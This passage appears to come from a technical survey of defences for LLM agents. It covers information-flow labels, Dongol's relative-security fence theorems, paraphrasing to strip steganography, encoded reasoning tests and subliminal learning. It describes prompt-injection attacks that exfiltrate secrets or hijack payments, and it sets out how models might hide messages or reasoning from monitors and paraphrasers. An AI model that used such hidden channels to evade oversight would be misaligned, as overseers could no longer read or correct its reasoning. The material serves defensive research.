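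A second theorem shows that endorsing data does not weaken the protection of secrets. No similar theorem holds for integrity, because endorsement is meant to let untrusted data influence a trusted action. A programmer can limit the damage by endorsing only values from a fixed list, as in FIDES's design. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a bound in bits for their version. A fixed list would not help with the bill, because an account number does not come from a short list.

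### Results on banking tasks

To test whether useful work was possible under these rules, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori. It first writes a program and tests it on invented data, using tools that change nothing. Errors at this stage cannot reveal real secrets, so the agent can retry freely. It then writes the final program and runs it once on the real data, which avoids the problem with CaMeL's retry loop.

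The evaluation used the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks. Running each task and attack pair three times on each of three models gave 1,296 attacked runs. The evaluation also included CaMeL on two of the models, but some of its attacked runs did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
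| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

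Randori resisted all but two of the 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off. Turning those policies on cut CaMeL's completion rate roughly in half.

The comparison somewhat favors Randori, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, enforces them less strictly, and lets its planner endorse data whenever the planner judges that the task requires it. With only 16 tasks, the 95% margins of error on the completion rates are also about 19 to 27 percentage points either way, so a fairly large difference between Randori and unprotected CaMeL could easily go unnoticed.

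The security figures are also weak evidence, because only five of 622 attacks succeeded even with CaMeL's policies off. Garby and colleagues explain this low number by sorting the 144 pairs of task and attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop it. Labels can make a difference only in the other 47.

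Both of Randori's failures came from the same pair, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the labels block this payment, but they would also block a legitimate one. FIDES had the same difficulty with tasks of this kind.

The experiment also simulated the bank, the files and the tools inside the language. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a real agent exchanges data with outside services that their model does not describe.

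### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol starts with a disclosure that the user wants. Alice authorises her assistant to send her availability to anyone who emails a meeting request, even if the sender is an attacker. The assistant violates noninterference, so in the LLMbda calculus a programmer or a planner would have to mark this disclosure as an exception. Dongol avoids such exceptions by comparing the assistant with a *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same *monitor*, the ordinary software that allows or refuses each tool call. The reference agent also reads untrusted text but never obeys instructions in it.

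An agent has *relative security* if every leak it has also exists in the reference agent. The idea comes from research on processors that save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. This can expose secrets that running the instructions in order would not.

For each run r, let Sec(r) be the secrets the agent reads, Act(r) the text the attacker supplies, and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. Two runs leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if the attacker supplies the same text in both but sees different things:

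leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂) means that Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

The agent is relatively secure if, for all of its completed runs r₁ and r₂,

leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⟹ leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂) for some runs v₁ and v₂ of the reference agent.

Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches. The attacker's text must be the same in v₁ and v₂, but it can differ from the text in r₁ and r₂.

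That last freedom lets the definition accept Alice's assistant. Suppose an attacker's email tells the assistant to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. The reference agent would ignore that email because it isn't a meeting request. But it would have sent the same calendar in reply to a genuine request, so the attacker gains nothing from the injection. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that, relative security fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

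### The Leaky and Fenced Summarisers

In Dongol's main example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her private account number, read the email, and show her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, though the plan doesn't include this. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the web address.

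Suppose two runs receive the same email, but the account number is 1111 in one and 2222 in the other. The *Leaky Summariser* obeys the email, and the attacker's server receives a different request in each run. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the attacker sees nothing in either run. Only the *Leaky Summariser* leaks the account number, so relative security fails.

The *Fenced Summariser* is the same agent with a different monitor, which withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still follow the instruction and request the page, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker sees nothing and the agent is relatively secure.

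### The fence theorem

A *fence* is a monitor that withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol's fence theorem guarantees relative security for every possible plan, under these conditions:

- The fence covers every tool that an injected instruction can call, and nothing gives those tools back later.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call. It cannot run a longer program or change the agent's stored data.
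- The model may obey at any time, but on a schedule fixed in advance. It cannot decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's replies.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it, but not their timing.
- The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem needs the further condition that the model cannot keep obeying injections forever.

In the proof, the reference agent waits whenever the real agent makes an injected call. The monitor refuses the call without any visible effect, so the two agents continue from the same position.

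Small changes to the conditions break the result. If the fence goes up only after the agent has read the email and then a secret, an injected call can send the secret out first. If the agent gets its tools back while the email is still in its context, it can still obey the email, so a long-running agent can safely regain its tools only after the software clears the model's context. If an injection can overwrite a variable, it can put a secret into a message that the plan was already going to send, and a fence on other tools does not stop this.

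Dongol's treatment of approvals shows why timing is on the list. Suppose Alice approves the exact wording of each reply, and an injection makes the agent try to send some private data first. The monitor allows this only if the data matches the approved reply word for word. The attacker receives one identical message either way, but it arrives slightly earlier when the data matches, so an attacker who can measure the delay learns whether it does. Approving the tool without fixing the wording is much worse, because the injected message can use up the approval.

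A fence also removes tools that the plan itself may need. An agent that has to reply to an email, for example, couldn't send the reply after reading it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too, so even a monitor that refused everything would pass. Developers therefore have to measure usefulness separately, as the AgentDojo experiments do.

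Dongol wrote the proofs, about 31,600 lines in all, with the help of Claude Code. Isabelle checked every proof, so readers do not have to trust the model's reasoning, only the definitions, which Dongol compared with the published versions by hand.

### Verdicts on the dual-LLM pattern

Dongol applied the same test to the dual-LLM agent described earlier, which replies to an outsider's email and gives the quarantined model both the email and Alice's private notes. An injection can attack this agent only by corrupting the quarantined model's answer.

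| Version | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Leaks | A corrupted answer can quote the notes |
| CaMeL-style labels | Secure | The answer depends on private notes, so the monitor refuses to send any reply, including an honest one |
| Labels, but the attacker sees the contents of refused requests | Leaks | The refused message can contain the notes |
| Labels, and the plan chooses between two fixed messages according to the answer | Leaks | Both messages are public, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes |

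The secure version stays secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because nothing reaches the outsider. In this example, it would be harmless to show the attacker which tool the monitor refused, but not the text of the refused message.

A plan that uses private data to choose between two messages leaks information about that data through an implicit flow. The plan still satisfies explicit secrecy, the property FIDES enforces, because neither message contains private data. Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode, which has the same gap. CaMeL's strict mode should close the gap because it labels values according to the conditions controlling them, but the proofs do not cover that mode.

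### What a deployment has to guarantee

The theorems apply only if the software around the model satisfies seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change its steps |
| Complete mediation | The monitor handles every tool call and every read from an untrusted source, and considers them one by one |
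| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps |
| Fresh sessions | Starting a new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted text |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources that the agent treats as trusted |

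Ordinary product features can violate these assumptions. Showing Alice a reply breaks limited observation if her screen automatically loads an image from the attacker's server. A calendar is not a trusted channel if outsiders can add invitations to it. An agent with a browser that bypasses the monitor breaks complete mediation.

Long-term memory breaks the assumption that each session starts clean. In a reported attack, a malicious page caused ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory, and the instruction then affected later conversations. Dongol modelled this and showed that a fence fails if it treats saved memory as part of a clean session. Treating the memory as untrusted text restores the guarantee, but the agent then loses access to the fenced tools whenever it loads its memory.

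Dongol leaves out several important cases: side channels, systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, including FIDES and most ordinary agents, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

### How much one query can reveal

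Relative security compares whether an attacker could tell two secrets apart, but does not limit how much the attacker learns from a single exchange. Dongol illustrates this with a reference agent that accepts one guess at a secret and replies only whether the guess is right, and a real agent that sends the entire secret after an injection.

If the secret is a four-digit PIN, the real agent's messages distinguish 1234 from 5678, but so would the reference agent's if the attacker guessed 1234. The same holds for every other pair of PINs, because the attacker's guess in the reference run may depend on the pair being compared. The agent therefore counts as relatively secure, even though one question to the reference agent reveals at most 1 bit and usually rules out only one PIN, while the injected message reveals all four digits.

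Dongol also defines a stricter property, *uniform* relative security, which fixes the reference agent's input before considering the secrets. One fixed guess cannot distinguish every pair of PINs, so the agent does not satisfy this property. The proof of the fence theorem also establishes uniform relative security, because it matches each run with a reference run that receives the same text.

Developers also can't safely combine verdicts. The Leaky Summariser is secure if it can only read email or only fetch web pages, but leaks when it can do both. Removing a tool can even make a secure agent leak. If the plan openly sends a secret to the attacker, an injection that sends the same secret by another route reveals nothing new. If the monitor then blocks the plan's own message, the injected message becomes a leak.

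### From leaks to hijacked actions

The fence theorem as first published covers only leaks, but an attacker may want money more than information. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) therefore extends the comparison to what an agent does. An agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can make it do only things that some attacker could also make the reference agent do, given the same trusted inputs.

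For example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Relative integrity fails if the agent obeys an instruction in the invoice to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. It also fails if the agent obeys an instruction to delete Bob's email. But it holds if the agent obeys an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice simply named Mallory as the payee. The instruction therefore gives the attacker no new ability. For the same reason, relative integrity would permit the invoice attack that Girrens and Wang describe. Dongol treats this as a weakness in the plan, which trusts whatever payee the invoice names, and would fix it by changing the plan.

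An agent can pass both tests and still be vulnerable, because some reference runs may reproduce the leak while others reproduce the action. Dongol therefore adds *relative robustness*, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both. It catches, for example, a support desk where an injection makes the model accept any customer's credentials. The fence theorem extends to relative integrity and relative robustness, but the proofs still do not cover side channels or the timing of actions.

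## Paraphrasing text to remove hidden messages

The monitors in the previous sections control which messages an AI system may send and to whom, but an approved message can still hide another in its wording. For example, the email assistant could hide a signal in its summary for the manager. *Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent, so that an observer does not suspect there is a message.

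In the First World War, censors sometimes replaced a word in a telegram with a synonym in case the original was part of a code. Futility Closet's *Followup* (2016) repeats a story from a 1917 printing magazine about a cable from Sweden to New York that read "Father is dead". The censor changed "dead" to "deceased", and the recipient in New York soon cabled back, "Is father dead or deceased?"

In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) call someone who alters messages to destroy any hidden content an *active warden*, and someone who only watches for suspicious messages a *passive warden*. In AI systems, the active warden is usually a paraphraser.

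### How rewording removes information

Suppose there are eight equally good ways to word a sentence. A writer who chooses freely among them can convey up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits beyond the sentence's meaning. If a program replaces whichever version the writer picks with one standard wording, the reader still gets the meaning but loses the 3 bits. Picking a new wording at random works just as well, because the new choice does not depend on the writer's.

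*Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) tries to measure how the information in stories divides between meaning and wording. It uses a rephrased version of a story to establish what each clause means, and counts the information that remains in the clause's exact words as *wording information*.

An ideal paraphraser's output would depend only on the meaning of the original text. This would be a kind of noninterference, with the original wording as the secret. A real paraphraser is a language model with the original in its context window, and it tends to reuse phrases. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a mild paraphraser's output shared between 46% and 74% of its pairs of adjacent words with the original. Researchers therefore have to measure how much hidden information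 gets through.

### Reasoning hidden in an answer

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) introduced a method for measuring how well paraphrasing removes hidden messages in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They were mainly concerned with *encoded reasoning*, in which a model hides reasoning steps in the wording of text that seems to say something else. Overseers who read the model's chain of thought would miss these steps. Training could encourage encoded reasoning if it rewards correct answers but penalises some of the steps that lead to them, perhaps because the steps are too long or because people dislike them.

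They first showed that a model could benefit from encoded reasoning. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to agree with a user's politics, which it had to work out from a biography using some arithmetic. The model matched the user's views 54% of the time when it answered directly, and 80% of the time when it was taught to hide an intermediate result in the wording of its answer. A control model that used the same wordings at random did no better than answering directly, so the improvement came from the hidden result. The experiment shows that a model can use a code it has learned from 2,000 examples, but not that a model would invent one. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately.

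Earlier experiments had found little sign of models doing this without such training. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an experiment that paraphrased more and more of a model's reasoning. Paraphrasing half of the reasoning should have disrupted any steps hidden in its exact wording, but the results gave no indication that such steps contributed much to accuracy. (The next section covers tests on newer models.) Roger and Greenblatt therefore had no natural examples to test a defence on, so they wrote programs to hide the messages.

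### Encode, paraphrase, decode, score

Their evaluation has four steps:

1. An encoder receives a question and a random message of a fixed number of bits. It writes an answer to the question that also hides the message.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder, which knows how the encoder works, reads the question and the rewritten answer and tries to recover the message.
4. A judge scores the answer before and after the rewriting.

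The last step limits both the paraphraser and the model. A paraphraser that ruins the answers is useless, and training would probably eliminate hidden messages that made the model's answers noticeably worse.

The encoders and decoders could call language models any number of times and run any other code. Roger and Greenblatt intended this to make the encoders and decoders stronger than a single model hiding messages as it writes. A defence that holds against them should then also hold against such a model.

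The researchers used 256 requests from AlpacaEval, a varied collection of instructions, many of which are open-ended, and 254 mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT. They measured quality as the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer from another model. For the mathematics problems, they scored only the quality of the reasoning and ignored whether the final answer was correct, since a paraphraser can easily copy it.

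Both paraphrasers were GPT-3.5-Turbo with different instructions. The plain paraphraser was told to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. The context-aware paraphraser also received the question and kept only information relevant to answering it. If an answer about train times contained an unrelated remark, the plain paraphraser would reword the remark and the context-aware one should drop it.

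In most of the experiments, the encoder used GPT-4, a stronger model than the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden message, because one that could read it might also pass it on. They expected the loss of quality to be tolerable because rewording a good answer is often easier than writing one.

A context-aware paraphraser might ignore the answer it receives and solve the problem itself, which would remove the hidden message along with the benefit of using a stronger model. This did not happen on the mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. They also scored higher than the reasoning GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote when given GPT-4's final answer as a hint.

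### Calculating the capacity

Let n be the length of the hidden message in bits, and f the share of messages that the decoder recovers whole. Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity, in bits per answer, as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The message has n bits of uncertainty before decoding, and the two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The decoder's guess is right with probability f. When it is wrong, the formula assumes that the paraphraser has scrambled the message completely, so each of the other 2ⁿ − 1 possibilities is equally likely.

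For a 30-bit message that the decoder recovers one time in ten, n = 30 and f = 0.1. The second term is 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.33, and the third is 0.9 × 30.15, or about 27.14. The capacity is therefore 30 − 0.33 − 27.14, or about 2.5 bits. The simpler estimate f × n gives 3 bits, which is too high because it assumes we can tell which of the decoder's outputs are right.

The assumption about scrambling makes the formula underestimate capacity when part of a message survives. Suppose a decoder always recovers the first 15 bits of a 30-bit message and guesses the rest. It gets the whole message right about once in 33,000 attempts, so the formula gives almost 0 bits, although the real capacity is 15. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge this problem and tried two other estimates, one that treats each bit separately and one that counts how many bits are wrong. Their results did not depend much on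 which estimate they used.

### Three bits per kilobyte

Before paraphrasing, some encoders could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, and only the encoders that harmed quality the most still conveyed more than 1 bit. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the mathematics problems averaged about 750 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is about 2.7 bits per kilobyte. This figure is the basis for the headline result that, under the right conditions, the best encoders in the study could hide no more than 3 bits per kilobyte on average.

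For comparison, Roger and Greenblatt measured the unpredictability of answers from Llama 2, a small open model, at roughly 600 bits per kilobyte. That is the most information anyone could hide in the answers without changing how the model normally writes.

Paraphrasing works best with a context-aware paraphraser and a check that penalises strange-looking answers. The check matters because a paraphraser can miss even a conspicuous message. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each detect an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q). If n = 30 and q = 0.9, this is 2.7 bits, even though the paraphraser detects nine messages out of ten. The check ruled out the most blatant encoders, but an encoder that adapted to the check still conveyed about 2 bits per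 answer.

Paraphrasing had little effect on quality for the mathematics problems but reduced it by 8% on AlpacaEval. Having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost at October 2023 prices. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to work better for tasks that depend on ideas, such as planning or medicine, than for poetry or editing, where the exact wording matters.

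At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 10-kilobyte chain of thought (perhaps 1,700 words) could carry 30 hidden bits. That is enough to pick out one of about a billion possibilities or, by the estimate Saunders used for low-bandwidth workers, to encode about 11 words of typical English. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that so little capacity would make encoded reasoning mostly useless, which seems right for a model that needs to work through a long plan.

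The limit is less reassuring about leaks. Thirty bits can hold two four-digit PINs, and the limit applies only to the average. In the worked example, the average is only 2.5 bits per answer, but one answer in ten delivers the entire 30-bit message. A model that writes thousands of texts could also send a long message in pieces, and a prearranged signal to begin some action needs only 1 bit.

A model reads its own earlier text as it writes, so if the software paraphrases only the finished chain of thought, the model has already used any steps it hid there. Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing at several points during the reasoning. For example, the software could stop the model after each kilobyte, paraphrase what it has written, and have it continue from the paraphrase. Only about 3 hidden bits per kilobyte could then reach the rest of the reasoning. The model could still use hidden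 steps between paraphrases, and very short pieces of text are hard to paraphrase.

### What the limit assumes

The limit of 3 bits is a measured rate, so to treat it as a guarantee about a particular model, a developer would have to assume that the encoders in the test were at least as good as anything the model could devise. Programs have some advantages over a model. They can run many steps of computation for each word, the encoder and decoder can be given a shared code in advance, and people can spend hundreds of hours improving them. Developers could also keep the results of that work out of a model's training data. But Roger and Greenblatt accept that a very capable model, after long training, might exploit features of language that human programmers would not think of.

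More recent evidence suggests that the test is harder on the defence than encoded reasoning would be. The encoder is given its message, whereas a model that hides its reasoning has to work out each step while disguising it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) describes one experiment in which a model was rewarded for hiding a series of values in ordinary answers. When the values were in the prompt, the model became almost perfect within about a hundred training steps. When it had to calculate them, it hid only 69% correctly after 760 steps, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

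Training on worked examples was more effective, but where hidden reasoning succeeded at all, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as passing on known values. The exception was a task that made hiding information especially convenient, where models learned hidden reasoning by every method Schulz and colleagues tried. Their results make encoded reasoning look less likely to arise by accident, but they are much less reassuring about a model that already has a secret and only needs to pass it to another model.

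The limit also depends on the paraphraser being unable to read the hidden message and preserve it, which becomes harder to arrange as models improve. Anderson and Petitcolas argue that an active warden may be able to block a hidden channel completely if the warden understands the communication as well as the people using it, and if the content separates cleanly from the parts that can vary freely. A paraphraser that is deliberately weaker than the writer is unlikely to meet the first condition. It may not produce another example as good as the one the writer chose, or identify which details of a program can change without breaking it. If the best model that developers trust falls far behind the best model they use, they may have to choose between poor paraphrases and incomplete ones.

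Roger and Greenblatt suggest reducing this problem by penalising writers for text that is hard to paraphrase. For instance, a writer might have to use the standard example of a concept where one exists, or follow strict rules for code layout. This moves some of the work from the paraphraser to whoever sets the rules.

A further assumption is that developers tune the paraphraser after the writer has stopped learning, so they can train it against the writer's habits. Roger and Greenblatt relied on this order when they excluded encoders that exploited particular weaknesses of their paraphraser. They argued that more training would fix those weaknesses, but they did not do that training. If the writer keeps learning while the paraphraser stays the same, the writer can instead learn to exploit the paraphraser's weaknesses. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) cites experiments in which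 models that learned under a paraphrasing defence could sometimes still communicate secretly.

Testing cannot prove that the limit holds for every possible writer. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some methods of hiding messages work even when a warden can make limited changes to the text. Their theorem concerns an idealised model of communication and does not establish whether a language model could learn such a method or how much information it could convey.

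### Information in the meaning

All of the assumptions so far concern wording. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues found in *Hand and Brain* (2026) that information carried by what a model chooses to say or do survives a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. A better paraphraser would not help, because it would still keep the meaning.

Their proposed defence aims to move some of these choices from the strong model to a small, trusted one. The small model has never seen the secret, so the secret cannot affect its choices. The dual-LLM pattern relies on the same reasoning to protect its planner, although it aims to stop an instruction from getting in rather than a secret from getting out.

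Anwar and colleagues tried making hidden content readable instead of removing it. They compared how much a text helped a model that knew the code with how much it helped a trusted model that didn't. A large difference suggests that the text contains something only the first model can use. They then trained a paraphraser to reduce this difference without making the text less useful to the first model, so that its best strategy was to state the hidden content openly. This almost eliminated the difference on a simple coin-tracking task. An overseer could then read the content and decide what to do about it. But the method needs a task on which the hidden content measurably affects performance, so the overseer must already have some idea of what to look for.

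### Losing content along with the message

Roger and Greenblatt's 8% loss of quality was a sign of a more general dilemma, which Anwar and colleagues examined using summaries of loan applications. They trained a model to hide one fact about the applicant in each summary, using six methods, and then to decide on the loan from the summary alone. Without paraphrasing, the model's decisions were 100% accurate with every method, whereas it could have reached only about 70% using the openly stated finances alone.

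They gave the paraphraser either mild instructions to keep every detail or aggressive instructions to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden message while preserving the content. To measure the damage from paraphrasing separately, they had another model compare 600 summaries with their paraphrases, and tested decisions on 2,000 summaries that contained nothing hidden.

| Measure | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
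|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding methods that still gave at least 84% accuracy | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Paraphrases that preserved the content | – | 97% | 84% |
| Accuracy with nothing hidden, all applications | 69% | 67% | 66% |
| Accuracy on applications that should succeed | 71% | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy on applications that should fail | 67% | 66% | 59% |

The mild paraphraser was safe to use but left most of the hidden information in place. The aggressive one removed much more but damaged about one summary in six. In one case, it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, it changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half". It also replaced exact figures with vague descriptions, which tended to remove the reasons for rejecting an application. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, but accuracy on applications that should be rejected fell by 8.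 A lender who looked only at the overall figure could easily miss that the paraphraser was causing bad loans to be approved.

Another way to limit the damage is to paraphrase only text that looks suspicious. Dimgba and Williams tested this on 104 answers with one type of hidden message. Rewriting every answer prevented the receiver from recovering the full message in 103 cases. When a detector set to raise few false alarms chose which answers to rewrite, the same rewriting prevented full recovery in only one case, because the detector missed almost all of the messages. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but also led to rewriting 35 of 104 answers that contained no hidden message.

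These results support paraphrasing everything that passes between two components, if the components can still do their work. But Dimgba and Williams measured success by whether the whole message survived, so part of it may have got through in some of the 103 cases. In a small trial, they also found that randomising the paraphrasing gave no lasting advantage over a fixed method.

Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) faced the same dilemma with internet traffic. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, they use the term *minimal requisite fidelity* for a level of accuracy that is good enough for users but still destroys hidden messages. Internet traffic follows formats with strict published meanings, so they were able to work out which details could vary without changing the meaning and build a warden that reset them. This gave high assurance of eliminating certain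 hidden channels. Prose has no such specification, so a paraphraser has to judge what matters each time.

Designers can avoid part of the difficulty by having components exchange information in a more restricted format than prose, such as the true-or-false answers in FIDES, which have no wording to paraphrase.

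## Tests of what text passes between models

People designed the encoders in Roger and Greenblatt's experiments to hide messages. Other experiments have tested whether language models put extra information into text without being asked. Researchers have reworded a model's reasoning to see whether it still works, and have trained one model on another's apparently meaningless output to see what else the model being trained learns.

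### Training a model on reworded reasoning

In 2025, Fabien Roger looked for encoded reasoning in an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On mathematics problems, this text looks much like a person's working, in which the model tries an approach, runs into a difficulty and backtracks. But the model could also encode information in the layout. For instance, it might record one bit by choosing a numbered list over a bulleted one, then use that bit later.

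If the model depended on such devices, rewording its reasoning should make the reasoning less useful. Roger took 10,000 correct chains of thought about mathematics and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them in a more standard style. For example, it changed "Actually I think I was making this too complicated" to "This is wrong. Let's try something different." Roger then *fine-tuned* (trained further) the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version before a developer trains it to be an assistant. One copy learned to reason from the paraphrases and another from the originals.

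Roger compared the copies on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using 1,500 answers. The copy trained on paraphrases scored about 1.4 percentage points lower. Reasoning raised scores by more than 50 points, so the model needed its chain of thought but did not seem to need the exact wording.

| Variation | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing each text in chunks, with slightly different instructions | Slightly lower than with whole-text paraphrases |
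| Using four weaker base models | Much lower overall, with little difference between paraphrases and originals |
| Deleting 5% of words at random (one weaker model) | Slightly lower |
| Deleting 20% of words at random (same model) | Much lower, whether the text was paraphrased or original |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000 instead of reasoning | Poor |

The last variation tested whether a long text helps simply by giving the model more room to compute, whatever the text contains, and the extra length alone did not help.

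The result for the chunked paraphrases is harder to interpret. Their style was less consistent, so they may have disrupted more hidden patterns, which would make the lower score slightly worrying. Poorer training data could explain the difference just as well, because the chunked version skipped a filtering step. In the main experiment, Roger had discarded the roughly 10% of texts whose length changed by more than a quarter.

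### How much encoded reasoning could remain

A small loss of accuracy means little if the paraphraser left most of the code intact. Roger dealt with this by guessing how much it had removed. If encoded reasoning adds G points of accuracy and paraphrasing destroys a fraction b of that gain, the measured loss is about b × G. Roger would have been very surprised if b were below 20%, given how much the paraphrases standardised and varied the wording. That gives

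G ≤ 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points,

which is small next to the 50 points that reasoning contributed.

The bound is rough. With 1,500 answers per model, chance could shift the difference between two scores by up to about 3.6 points either way. A true loss of 5 points is therefore hard to exclude, and it would raise the bound to 25 points. Roger said that a 5-point loss in a future model would be very concerning. Reasoning may also have diminishing returns. If a few visible steps produce most of the 50 points, a model could do a lot of hidden thinking that barely affects its score.

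The 20% figure is also open to challenge. A reader objected that a paraphraser might change the wording in a consistent way and so preserve the pattern. Suppose the model always writes an equation after a numbered list. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one, a model trained on the result can learn to write an equation after a bulleted list. Roger agreed that swapping the two kinds of list would achieve nothing, but said that using bullets everywhere, or choosing at random, would remove the pattern. The paraphraser was told to standardise the text, and its output was partly random, but nobody measured how close it came to full standardisation or full randomness.

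Another reader worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might already know the newer model's code and preserve it in its paraphrases. Roger thought this very unlikely but agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was reluctant to paraphrase such long texts. A stronger objection is that the newer model had little reason to hide extra information in its wording, because its chains of thought were allowed to be long. Roger took the results mainly as evidence against the view that models would do this even under mild pressure, simply because English is inefficient.

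### Rewording during the reasoning

Roger and Greenblatt had proposed paraphrasing a chain of thought at intervals while the model writes it. This would be a more direct test than training on paraphrases. If the model still reached the right answers, it could not have needed the original wording of any block of text after that block was paraphrased.

In exploratory trials, paraphrasing the model's reasoning lowered its accuracy. But accuracy on MATH also fell, by 7%, when Roger asked the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks and left the wording unchanged. The unfamiliar format evidently interfered with the model's performance, so a loss of accuracy under paraphrasing is not good evidence of encoded reasoning.

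A fairer version would first train the model on reasoning divided into blocks, then compare its accuracy with and without paraphrasing. Roger and a reader discussed this design. They also considered training the model with the paraphraser in place, but the model might then learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A model can also pass on information that nobody, including the model, is trying to send. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. A student model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output seems unrelated to the trait.

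*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The teacher's instructions tell it that it loves owls. It then receives a few numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and a request to continue the sequence. It might reply with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. The student starts as a copy of the same model and trains on thousands of the remaining replies, but it never sees the instruction about owls.

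Researchers then ask the student, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers trained to behave badly across a wide range of situations also passed on bad behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Other traits passed through code and through chains of thought about mathematics.

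Training on any set of numbers could change a model's answers, so these experiments need a control student trained in the same way on output from a teacher without the trait. If only the student of the teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer them too, the training procedure alone cannot be the cause.

### Why filtering by meaning fails

A filter for meaning checks each example and removes those that mention or suggest the trait. These data may contain none, because the signal is a statistical pattern spread across thousands of examples.

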